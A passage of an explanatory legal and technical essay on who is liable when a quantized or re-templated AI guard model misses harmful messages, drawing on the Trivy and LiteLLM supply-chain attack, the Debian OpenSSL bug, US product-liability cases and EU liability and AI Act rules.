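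One of the victims was LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models from many companies. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, say they believe an altered copy of Trivy ran during a routine scan and exposed the credentials they used to publish the program. OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, also traces the attack to the Trivy scan. On 24 March, attackers published two harmful versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main repository for Python software. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

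The attackers are the most to blame. Responsibility among the other parties differs from the Debian case, where OpenSSL's own release was sound and people who used it directly were safe. Trivy's bad code came from Aqua's official source, and its users had downloaded the program from the right place, under the right name. Only Aqua could have replaced all the credentials after the first break-in.

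LiteLLM was both a victim of the Trivy attack and the official source of a second one. Dholakia and Jaff acknowledge that every step of their build process shared one environment, that long-lived publishing credentials were available in it, and that the process didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy. LiteLLM's users could therefore complain about LiteLLM much as LiteLLM could complain about Aqua.

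If attackers took over A's repository account and replaced its guard model with a weakened one, A would be in Aqua's position. Nobody could fault C for downloading the guard from A's own page, though some might ask why C deployed the new file without testing it.

In the Trivy case, users would have benefited from the kind of vendor Laurie complained about in 2008, one who comes between a program's users and its authors. Aqua also sells a commercial product that contains its own modified version of Trivy. That version deliberately lags behind the public one, and Aqua adds new code only after a security review. As far as Aqua can tell, the harmful release never reached the product. A modifier who reviews each release can protect users from a bad original, so the Debian case is a poor argument for banning modification.

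### What pinning would have changed

Pinning means making software use one fixed version of a component instead of the newest. Pinning to a version number relies on the publisher's labels, which the Trivy attackers moved. Pinning to a file's hash ensures that the software accepts only that exact file. Aqua now recommends pinning its companion tools to an exact commit, a recorded state of the code identified by a hash.

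If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to the hash of a safe release from before 19 March, its scan would have kept using that release. By Dholakia and Jaff's account, the attackers would then not have obtained the publishing credentials through Trivy. LiteLLM's official Docker image gives some support for this, because it used pinned components and did not include the bad packages. Customers who ran it were therefore unaffected.

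Pinning a version can also preserve a fault. Someone who pinned Debian's OpenSSL in 2007 would have kept the broken generator, and would have missed the 2008 repair unless they followed Debian's announcements. LiteLLM plans to combine pinning with a waiting period before each upgrade, to give others time to discover problems. The wait works well against an attack that somebody notices within hours, but does little against a mistake that stays hidden for 20 months.

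In the invented case, C could pin B's file and be sure that nobody had swapped it, but C would still be running an untested 4-bit guard. D has no file to pin, because it only sends messages to C's server. D would need C to offer numbered versions of the whole service, including the template, and to promise not to change a version after releasing it.

### Marking changes and protecting names

The GNU General Public License, a widely used licence for free software, requires people who modify a program to identify their changes. Version 2, from 1991, requires a prominent notice in each changed file with the date of the change. According to its preamble, recipients should know they don't have the original, so that other people's mistakes don't harm the original authors' reputations. Version 3, from 2007, requires a dated notice for the modified work and cites users' interests as a further reason.

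The Apache licence doesn't require the notice to include a date, but a date is useful. If A announced a fault in its guard and released a corrected file in June, D could tell from a notice dated March that B had converted the faulty file.

OpenSSL had a different licence, but Debian's practice broadly served the purpose of the GPL rule. Its policy was to distribute the original source code and its own changes separately, so anyone could see that Debian had altered the library. The bug still went unnoticed for 20 months. Marking a change lets other people check it, but they may not do so.

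Mozilla used its Firefox trademark to get more control over modified versions of the browser. Debian had been shipping Firefox with its own patches and without the official logo, because the logo's terms conflicted with Debian's rules on free software. In 2006, Mozilla told Debian that a browser called Firefox had to have the logo and that Mozilla had to approve the patches. Debian refused because it wanted to add security fixes, without asking Mozilla, to old versions that Mozilla no longer supported. It renamed the browser Iceweasel and used that name for about ten years.

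The dispute ended in 2016. The logo's terms were no longer an obstacle, and Mozilla accepted that Debian's patches did not make the browser worse, so Debian went back to the name Firefox.

While the separate name lasted, people could tell that Debian was responsible for its browser, and Mozilla didn't have to answer for patches it hadn't approved. But the new name didn't make the code any safer, and it probably confused some users who were looking for Firefox. The original developer of a guard could copy Mozilla's approach and reserve the guard's name for derivatives it has checked, which would be stricter than Meta's and Google's current naming rules. It would then need to test every conversion that somebody wanted to publish under the name, whereas Mozilla could check Debian's patches by reading them.

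### Where guard models differ from software

The harmful part of Debian's change was one line long. A competent reader who saw it in context could understand what it did, and restoring the line completely repaired the random number generator. A 4-bit conversion of Llama Guard 4 can alter most of its 12 billion weights, and a reader could not learn which messages the guard misses by inspecting them.

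B's method is easier to inspect than its result. The name of the conversion program and its settings fit on a few lines, and someone who has them can repeat the conversion from A's file and compare the output. Programmers do much the same with reproducible builds. For a fine-tuned guard, a reviewer would also need the training data. If B had published only the finished weights, outsiders could do little more than test them.

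However, guards are easier to test than OpenSSL was. The broken random number generator would have passed ordinary tests because each run looked normal on its own. A small test would reveal a large loss of recall in a guard, so B has less excuse than Roeckx for missing a serious fault.

Faults are harder to define in a guard than in a key generator. Once people understood the OpenSSL bug, nobody defended a generator that could produce only 32,767 keys, and Debian could announce that one version was broken and the next was fixed. A guard misses some harmful messages even when it works as intended, and a modifier may accept a small loss of recall in return for a smaller file. A and B might never agree on whether a loss of two percentage points is a defect or a reasonable trade-off for running the guard on cheaper hardware.

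The largest difference is in the people behind the modified copies. Debian had a named maintainer, a security team that published a signed advisory, a public bug tracker and a system for delivering corrected packages. Its archives still show who asked what in 2006, and seven years after making the change, Roeckx was still answering questions about it in *Valgrind patch leftovers* (2013) and defending the harmless part that Debian had kept. B may be an account with no contact address. If B loses interest, nobody takes over the file, and C will not receive a corrected one automatically.

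Some republishers of models, such as Red Hat AI and lmstudio-community, are much closer to Linux distributions. It would be reasonable to expect organizations of that size to follow Debian in keeping a public record of changes, providing an address for reporting faults, and issuing an advisory when one of their files is faulty. A student who uploads a single conversion can't run a security team, but could still fill in a short model card.

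## Who compensates a person harmed

In the invented case, the injured user's strongest claims would probably be against D, which ran the chatbot, and C, which sold the checks, in both the United States and the European Union. A has better defences because other people changed its guard. If B is an unpaid hobbyist, B mostly escapes strict product liability but could still have to pay for carelessness. The user would find causation hardest to prove, because a guard that misses a message only fails to stop harm that something else caused.

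### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product has to pay even if it was careful. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

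American courts recognize defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. If a transfer error corrupted a guard's weights file, the guard would have a manufacturing defect. A guard whose training did not cover overdoses might have a defective design, and a model card that omitted a known weakness might be an inadequate warning. In design cases, courts weigh the likelihood of harm against the burden of preventing it, which brings strict liability close to negligence.

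Courts usually judge a product's design as it was when the product left its maker. If someone changes the product later, courts have to decide whether the maker is still responsible. New York's highest court has addressed this question for decades in cases about physical safety guards.

### A hole in a safety gate

Gerald Robinson, 17, had worked at a plastics factory for about three weeks when a moulding machine closed on his hand. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted the machine with a gate that covered the moulds and a switch that kept the machine from running while the gate was open. Robinson's employer wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, but the closed gate got in the way, so the employer cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. The machine could then run with the gate shut, but a hand could still reach the moulds.

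Reed-Prentice knew about this because its staff had seen the same hole in earlier machines at the factory. It had written to the customer to complain but refused to change the design. A jury assigned it 40 percent of the liability. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals overturned the verdict. The court held that a manufacturer must make a product that is safe when sold, but isn't liable when a third party destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

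Judge Fuchsberg dissented, comparing the sale of the machine to giving a loaded gun to a child. This was the fourth such machine the factory had bought, and the factory couldn't make its beads on any of them without cutting the gate. An expert had described two simple fixes for the $28,000 machine. Controls that needed both of the operator's hands would have cost $200, and a gate that moved vertically would have cost $400 to $500.

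A would rely on *Robinson* because B and C changed A's guard after release, but the case fits imperfectly. Reed-Prentice objected to the hole, whereas developers of open guards invite people to adapt them. The court was also thinking of someone who deliberately bypasses a safety feature, and B was trying to keep the guard working on cheaper hardware.

New York makes an exception for products designed to be usable without their safety feature. It comes from *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985), a case about a forklift with its overhead guard removed. The appeal court distinguished *Robinson* because the hole in that case had permanently destroyed the gate and nobody could think it was meant for versatility or easier cleaning. A user could argue that a guard model published for adaptation is more like the forklift, and A could reply that it never meant anyone to run its model with lower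 recall.

### A duty to warn

Luis Liriano was also 17 and had been in his job for a week when a meat grinder caught his hand. Hobart had sold the grinder with a safety guard, but somebody removed it while Liriano's employer had the machine. The grinder had no warning on it to use it only with the guard attached.

*Robinson* ruled out a claim about the grinder's design, but in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998) the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about the consequences of a modification. A manufacturer can easily add a warning label, even though it can't design a machine that is impossible to alter.

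In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, then considered whether a jury could find that Hobart should have warned people about a danger as obvious as a meat grinder's. The court called the question close and upheld the verdict against Hobart, reasoning that a warning can also tell people about a safer alternative. Drivers who can see a steep hill learn little from a sign reading "steep grade", but they may change their route if a sign points to a flatter road. Similarly, workers who know that grinders are dangerous may not know that guards exist and that they can ask for one.

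The first jury assigned 5 percent of the companies' liability to Hobart and 95 percent to the employer. A second jury put one third of the fault on Liriano himself, so Hobart's share works out to about 3 percent of the total.

Later courts have kept the duty fairly narrow. In *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc* (1999), a New York appeals court refused to apply *Liriano*, stressing that Hobart had known its customers routinely removed the guards. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a later case in which the design and warning claims both failed, partly because nothing suggested that a missing warning had caused the injury.

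A knows at least as much as Hobart did about what people do with its product, because the model tree on Hugging Face lists many of the conversions, but it doesn't know which are dangerous. A general warning that the guard can make mistakes would do as little good as the first road sign. A could more usefully warn that 4-bit conversions may miss more messages and link to a converted file it has tested. This would take almost no effort if A already offers such a file, as Meta does for its smallest guard. Because B copied A's model card unchanged, the warning would have appeared on B's page, where C could read it.

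### When the safety feature was weak to begin with

*Robinson* protects the maker of a product that was safe when sold. *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014) shows how a manufacturer can lose that protection. Jessica Bowers, aged 16, was helping her stepfather dig post holes when the digger's rotating shaft caught her jacket, and she lost her right arm above the elbow. A plastic shield should have covered the part that caught her. The grape farmer who owned the digger had removed the shield after it broke repeatedly and hadn't bought a new one, which would have cost $40 and taken at most half an hour to fit.

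The companies that made and sold the digger said the farmer had substantially modified it. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the verdict against the two that had not settled, because the jury could find that the shield was defective from the start. One engineer testified that the shield had sometimes hit the ground in field tests, yet the manufacturer never tested how many such impacts it could withstand. The jury awarded about $8.8 million and assigned 35 percent of the liability to the distributor, 30 percent each to the manufacturer and the farmer, 3 percent to the stepfather and 2 percent to the dealer.

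Judge Smith, dissenting, thought *Robinson* plainly covered the case. The farmer had ignored large warning labels, and in Smith's view the jury had looked for the defendants with the most money.

*Hoover* may be the most dangerous of these cases for A, because developers know that many people will run a guard at 4 bits. If A never checked whether its guard survives ordinary quantization, a lawyer could compare the guard to a shield that nobody tested for contact with the ground. Tests by A would be a good answer, as would evidence that careful conversions work, such as Red Hat AI's result for Llama Guard 4. That evidence would suggest that B's method was at fault.

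### Components and safety work done for others

A's guard is also a component of someone else's product. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, a component supplier is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building it into the product in a way that made the product defective. Publishing a file with general instructions probably doesn't count as substantial participation. If A's engineers had helped C write its template, A would face a much greater risk of liability.

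The company that assembles the product can less easily blame its suppliers. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a defective wheel injured the owner of a car. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable manufacturer, but the court still held Buick liable because it should have put the parts of its cars through "ordinary and simple tests". National Law Review's *How Far Is Too Far?* gives two reasons for holding manufacturers liable for parts they bought: they are in a better position to find the defects, and they profit from the sale. D could have tested C's service before launch by sending it 200 harmful messages and counting the misses.

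Another rule applies because C sells safety work. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who undertakes a service that they should recognize as necessary to protect third parties must perform it with reasonable care. Someone who fails to do so is liable for physical harm to those third parties if their carelessness increased the risk, they had taken over a duty that their customer owed, or somebody relied on them. C's checks exist to protect D's users. If C lowered the guard's recall with an untested template, and D relied on C instead of running its own guard, the user would have a good claim against C despite never having dealt with it.

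This rule also covers unpaid services, so it could in theory apply to a hobbyist. But B provided no continuing service to anyone, and strict product liability applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products. The better claim against an unpaid B concerns the model card. Under the Restatement, a person who carelessly gives false information is also liable for physical harm that results when someone reasonably acts on it. B's model card stated a recall figure that nobody had measured on B's file. C would have to argue that it relied on that figure, and B would answer that a company selling safety checks should have run its own test.

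### AI as a product, California's AB 316 and bills in Congress

These rules on defective products apply to a guard only if the law treats it as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in a mushroom guide as a product, after readers who trusted the book fell seriously ill. But it suggested that software might be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let her pursue Google as a component maker. The parties later agreed to settle, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

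The distinction between a failed function and an expression of ideas is easier to apply to a guard than to a chatbot. When a guard returns "safe" for a dangerous message, the complaint is that it didn't work, and hardly anyone would call its verdict an expression of ideas. Even if a court decided that a guard wasn't a product, the user could still sue for negligence.

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this argument. Air Canada had made a similar argument in British Columbia, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and a tribunal ordered it to pay a passenger $812.02.

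The law would change little in the invented case, because defendants in a supply chain can blame each other instead of the machine. B could no longer blame the guard's own behaviour, but it could still blame C's template, since the law expressly permits evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would go much further by treating AI systems as products nationwide and making developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, and dangerous defects. It was introduced on 29 September 2025 and is before the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

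The bill treats someone who deploys an AI as a developer if they substantially modify it. The change must alter the AI's purpose, function, design or use, and the original developer must have neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. B's conversion would probably fail the second condition, because the licences of open guards permit modification and quantization is widely expected. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* summarizes the developer's exemption from strict liability as covering harm caused by a substantial modification, but the bill exempts only harm "solely caused" by one. If a message slipped through because of both B's conversion and a weakness in A's original, the exemption would not protect A.

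Two other provisions would help the user. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the court may hold the deployer liable instead, so C or D could have to pay if B is anonymous. Developers also couldn't use a contract with a deployer to limit their liability unreasonably, which would weaken the disclaimers in licences.

More recent proposals mostly concern AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy addresses hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft of September 2026 would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington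 block unsafe models*). Depending on its final wording, it could override AB 316. The White House and much of Hawley's party disagree with his position (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*), so none of these bills is likely to pass easily.

### The European directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853, on liability for defective products, defines software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud. C's hosted guard is therefore a product under the directive, even though C never sends anyone a file.

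The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software. Meta published Llama Guard 4 in 2025, so a claim over its original file would fall under the old rules, while a substantially modified version first sold in 2027 should fall under the new ones. Member states have until the same date to write the Directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

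A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented it and how people could be expected to use it. If the product is meant to prevent damage, they also consider any failure to do so. This applies to guard models as well as smoke alarms, but it is only one factor, and nobody can reasonably expect a guard to catch everything. The copied model card may matter more. If it states a recall of 85 percent and B's file achieves 70 percent, the file is less safe than people would expect from the card.

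Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as its manufacturer. If product-safety law doesn't define which changes are substantial, a change must meet two conditions to qualify. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. A conversion that lowered recall by 15 points would meet most of these requirements. B's best reply would be that A had foreseen quantization.

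American and European rules therefore give very different weight to what the original developer foresaw:

| Rule | Effect if A foresaw B's change |
|---|---|
| *Robinson* | A still doesn't answer for the design, if the guard was safe when released |
| *Liriano* | A may have to warn people about the change |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | The change isn't a substantial modification, so A can't use that exemption |
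| EU directive | Unless other safety law sets a different test, the change probably isn't substantial, so it doesn't make B a manufacturer |

The European rule could leave neither A nor B liable. B could argue that its change was too predictable to make it a manufacturer. A could argue that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the guard, which is a defence. A loses that defence if it kept control of the product, and "control" includes authorizing somebody else's modification. It is uncertain whether an open licence that permits every modification in advance counts as authorizing B's. According to the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible, which supports A's position but doesn't settle the question.

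A modifier who counts as a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This works well for machines, since someone who replaces a car's engine shouldn't have to pay for its faulty seat belts. But quantization changes almost every part of a guard, so B would have to argue that the original would have missed the same message. C could more easily separate its template from the weights, but it wouldn't gain much, because it sells the two together as its own product.

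If a defective component made the finished product defective, the injured person can claim against the component's maker as well as the product's maker. D would be liable for its whole chat service, including the guard, and C for the guard. A component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the larger product or in the instructions given by that product's maker. C could use this defence if, for example, D had told C to turn off the self-harm category.

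### Free software and the unpaid hobbyist

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. Posting such software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. If B is a student who converts guards as a hobby, the user can't claim against B under the Directive. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that builds the free software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, which for B's file means C and then D.

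The exclusion does not apply if B charges for the file, or takes personal data in exchange and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. The Directive also does not replace national negligence law, so the user could still sue B for negligence, for example in a French or German court.

A's position is harder to predict. A company that supplies something for free can still be acting in the course of business, for example to attract customers to its paid models. The licence also matters, because the preamble describes free and open-source software as software that anyone may run, change and redistribute. Apache 2.0 fits that description. Meta's Llama licence restricts who may use a model and for what, so a guard released under it may not qualify even if nobody makes money from it.

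### Collecting the money

When several companies are liable under the Directive, the injured person can demand the full amount from any of them. If a court awards €500,000 and C goes bankrupt, D has to pay all of it and can then try to recover a share from whoever else was responsible. D can't reduce the award by pointing out that a third party, such as an unpaid B, contributed to the harm.

No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, so the disclaimers in A's licence and C's terms of service wouldn't affect the user's claim. But if a very small firm supplies software for a larger product, the product's manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from that firm. A small host might insist on such a clause before selling to D.

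Once the user has shown that the claim is plausible, the Directive also lets a court order C to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That could include the template and the server logs. If C refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless C proves otherwise.

### Proving that the guard made a difference

If someone had a duty to provide protection, courts can treat its absence as a cause of the injury, even though a guard never injures anyone directly. Here, the user was already in distress, and D's chatbot wrote the reply. The safety gate and the meat grinder's guard didn't injure anyone directly either, and courts generally have no difficulty with this.

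It is easier to prove that a modification caused an injury when the guard is physical. The court in *Robinson* said that an intact gate would have made the accident "an impossibility". An intact guard model would only have made the harm less likely, so the user has to show both that it would have flagged the message and that flagging it would have prevented the injury.

In the earlier example, recall fell from 85 to 70 percent, and the original guard would have caught half of the messages that the modified guard missed. If withholding the chatbot's reply and showing a helpline number would have prevented the injury in 60 percent of such cases, the chance that the original guard would have prevented it is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. American courts normally require more than 50 percent in a civil case, so the user would lose. If D's log survives and a rerun shows that the original guard flags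 this message, the 0.5 rises to nearly 1, the chance rises to about 60 percent, and the user could win.

The Second Circuit's opinion in *Liriano* gives an injured person some help in proving causation. Hobart argued that nobody had shown a warning would have changed anything. The court answered that when conduct is negligent because it tends to cause a certain injury, and that injury follows, the defendant has to produce evidence that its negligence made no difference. This applies only if the negligence greatly increased the risk. A conversion that raised the guard's misses from 15 to 30 percent of harmful messages doubled the chance of a miss. Red Hat AI's conversion raised misses by only about 2 percent in relative terms, so inferring that it caused a particular miss would be hard to justify.

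The Directive's presumptions are broader. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court presumes causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, causation or both, as long as the user shows that they are likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions, and B or C would naturally try to do so with the four runs described earlier.

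What the user has to prove also depends on the defendant. A user who sues B has to show that a competent conversion or an honest label would have prevented the harm. For the label, that may mean showing that C would have chosen another file if B had written "not retested". In a claim against D, the user can rely on the whole service, including the chatbot's reply. D could be liable even if A's original guard would have missed the message, because a reasonable company might have added a second guard or trained its chatbot better.

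Cases about self-harm are harder still, because American courts have often treated self-harm as the person's own act and therefore not the defendant's responsibility. They are less willing to do so if the defendant's job was to prevent it. Both systems also let courts reduce an award for the injured person's own fault, as the jury did with Liriano. It would be odd for C to argue that the person was at fault, since C sold a guard that was supposed to recognize people in this situation.

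### Who should pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who later wrote the Second Circuit's *Liriano* opinion as a judge, gave the best-known answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the accidents they prevent.

In the invented case, C is probably best placed to prevent the harm. Neither A nor B knows about C's template. D could test the service, but each of C's other customers would have to do the same. If a thorough test costs $2,000 and C has 50 customers, C can protect all of them for $2,000, while separate tests by every customer would cost $100,000. D is the next best placed, because it knows its users best and can add other protections.

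People can accept Calabresi's principle and still disagree about a case. Fuchsberg thought Reed-Prentice should pay because it could have made its machine safe for $200. Smith thought the farmer in *Hoover* should pay because he could have replaced the shield for $40. Both looked for a cheap precaution, but Fuchsberg found it with the manufacturer and Smith found it with the user. With guards, who can most easily take the precaution can also depend on the fault. A is best placed to correct a gap in the original training, and C is best placed to find a bad combination of file and template.

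In *Escola v. Coca Cola* (1944), a bottle broke in a waitress's hand, as Open Casebook recounts. Justice Roger Traynor of California argued in a separate opinion that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even when they weren't negligent, because they can insure against the cost and spread it among their customers. That reasoning also favours claims against C and D, which have customers, over claims against someone who gives a guard away and so can't raise its price to cover the cost.

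The political case for liability is simpler. Senator Josh Hawley's office announced the AI LEAD Act in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), which quotes his comparison of AI with a defective toy car that injures a child. Parents can sue the toy's maker, and Hawley sees no reason to treat AI differently. In a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters of AB 316 argue that liability promotes safety without a government programme.

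The main objection is that liability discourages people from publishing useful tools. Two industry groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, thought AB 316 would stifle innovation and increase liability, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. In 2023, the Python Software Foundation, a non-profit that maintains the Python programming language, complained that drafts of the EU directive and a related cybersecurity law could make it pay for faults in any product that contained Python, although it earned nothing from those products. The final directive addresses much of this concern by excluding non-commercial software.

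The objection is strongest for A and an unpaid B. A earns nothing when a stranger downloads its guard, so even a small risk of a large judgment could outweigh the benefit of publishing it. A might then offer the guard only as a paid service, which might leave small chat services without one. It is unclear how likely this is. Meta released Muse Glimmer when AB 316 was already in force, but that law is mild, so the release is only weak evidence that liability would not deter publication.

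The objection is weaker for C, though it still has some force. If C had to pay one judgment of $500,000 for every billion messages, its costs would rise by 50 cents per 1,000 messages, which could well be more than it spends on computing for a small guard. A higher price might lead some customers to drop the guard. But they would still be liable for their own chatbots, and having no guard would weaken their defense in court, so most would have a reason to keep paying. A negligence rule would burden C less than the Directive, because C could avoid liability by testing carefully and keeping the results.

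An unpaid B should probably be exempt from strict liability, as the Directive provides, but this doesn't justify exempting B from responsibility for the model card. B told people there that an untested file had A's recall. One line would have corrected this, and requiring that line is unlikely to stop anyone from sharing a guard.

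## Duties under the EU AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's AI Act would require very little of A, B or C in the invented case, because D's ordinary chat service is not a "high-risk" system. If D sold a chatbot as a treatment for depression, D would have to show an outside assessor that the whole product, including its guard, was safe, and C would have to give D information about the guard. Those rules don't apply until August 2028. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and devices, has required manufacturers to report some faults since September 2026. A guard's failure to catch a message about self-harm probably isn't a security fault under that Act.

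### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it and put it through a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the duties as part of the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a package of amendments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the package law on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and exam supervision, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates,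 such as medical devices. The rules in Article 25 on responsibility along the supply chain start on the same dates.

High-risk systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If D replaced the guard in an old medical chatbot in 2029, the whole chatbot might therefore come under the Act.

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble lists prompt guardrails and content classifiers among the possible safeguards, which should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. A provider that relied on a compressed guard would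 need test results for the compressed version, because a model card copied from the original would not include them. Fines for breaking the Act's bans go up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, so providers of image generators have a strong reason to retest their guards now.

### Is a guard a safety component?

The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of "safety component" in Article 3. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A's guard seems to qualify because A published it partly to catch messages about self-harm, while a guard that flags fake reviews does not.

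The definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* define the intended purpose as the one the provider gives in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so A's model card would count as evidence. The intended purpose of gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to determine because the integrator writes the policy. The same weights could be a safety component in a crisis-support app but not in a gaming forum.

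Under Article 6(1), a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that EU safety law covers and that needs an assessment by an outside body. An ordinary chat service does not meet these conditions, but a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression probably does, because it would count as a medical device. Article 25(3) then makes the product's manufacturer the provider of the guard too, if the two reach the market together under the manufacturer's name. D would then have to answer to regulators for a guard it rents from C.

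Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the Commission interprets the assessment test broadly in its draft, which would classify more AI in regulated products as high-risk than businesses may have assumed.

### When somebody else becomes the provider

A company can take over a provider's duties without having built the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which has the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen.

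The simplest way to become the provider of a high-risk system that is already on the market is to put one's own name or trademark on it. The parties can still agree by contract to divide the duties differently. Renaming a guard that isn't high-risk has no effect under this rule.

Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its provider. Suppose D's medical chatbot passed its assessment with A's 16-bit guard, and a clinic that bought the chatbot swaps in B's 4-bit file to save memory. The swap is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the chatbot's compliance with the high-risk requirements, which include accuracy. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists replaced guardrails, reconfigured filters and new safety thresholds among the changes that can affect compliance. Schnurr also suggests that regulators could set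 numerical limits where feasible. For example, a limit of two percentage points of lost recall would allow a conversion as careful as Red Hat AI's but not one that lost 15 points.

D could settle much of this in advance. If its original assessment covered any replacement guard that came within two points of A's recall on a fixed set of messages, the clinic could make the swap without becoming a provider. The clinic would have to run the test first, which B failed to do.

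People can miss the effects of small changes when they judge each one separately. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to decide when to raise an alarm. A routine update makes the first more accurate, but the second may get worse because it now receives scores unlike those it was tested on. Guards can have the same problem. In the earlier example, B's conversion and C's template together lost far more detections than the sum of their separate losses.

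The last way is to give a system a new, high-risk purpose. For example, a school-software company could write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard to detect cheating in online exams. Annex III lists the detection of prohibited behaviour during tests, so the company would become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any of the model's weights.

These routes are all hard to apply to B. Article 25(1) concerns AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one part of a system, so a file of weights alone may not count as a system. A provider must also place the system on the market in the course of a commercial activity. That can include giving it away, but it probably excludes a student who converts guards as a hobby.

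### What the first provider still owes

Once someone else takes over, the first provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. The Omnibus specifies that the first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. In the clinic's case, D would have to tell the clinic which kinds of message the original guard tended to miss. A first provider that fails to cooperate can now be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

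A first provider is exempt from this rule if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. OpenAI could state this in the documentation of gpt-oss-safeguard and would then owe the school-software company nothing under the rule. The exception doesn't seem to help D, whose medical chatbot was high-risk from the start.

### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) covers suppliers who have not become providers. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. D and C would need one for the medical chatbot. A good agreement would identify the exact guard file and template, give their recall when used together, and require C to warn D before changing either.

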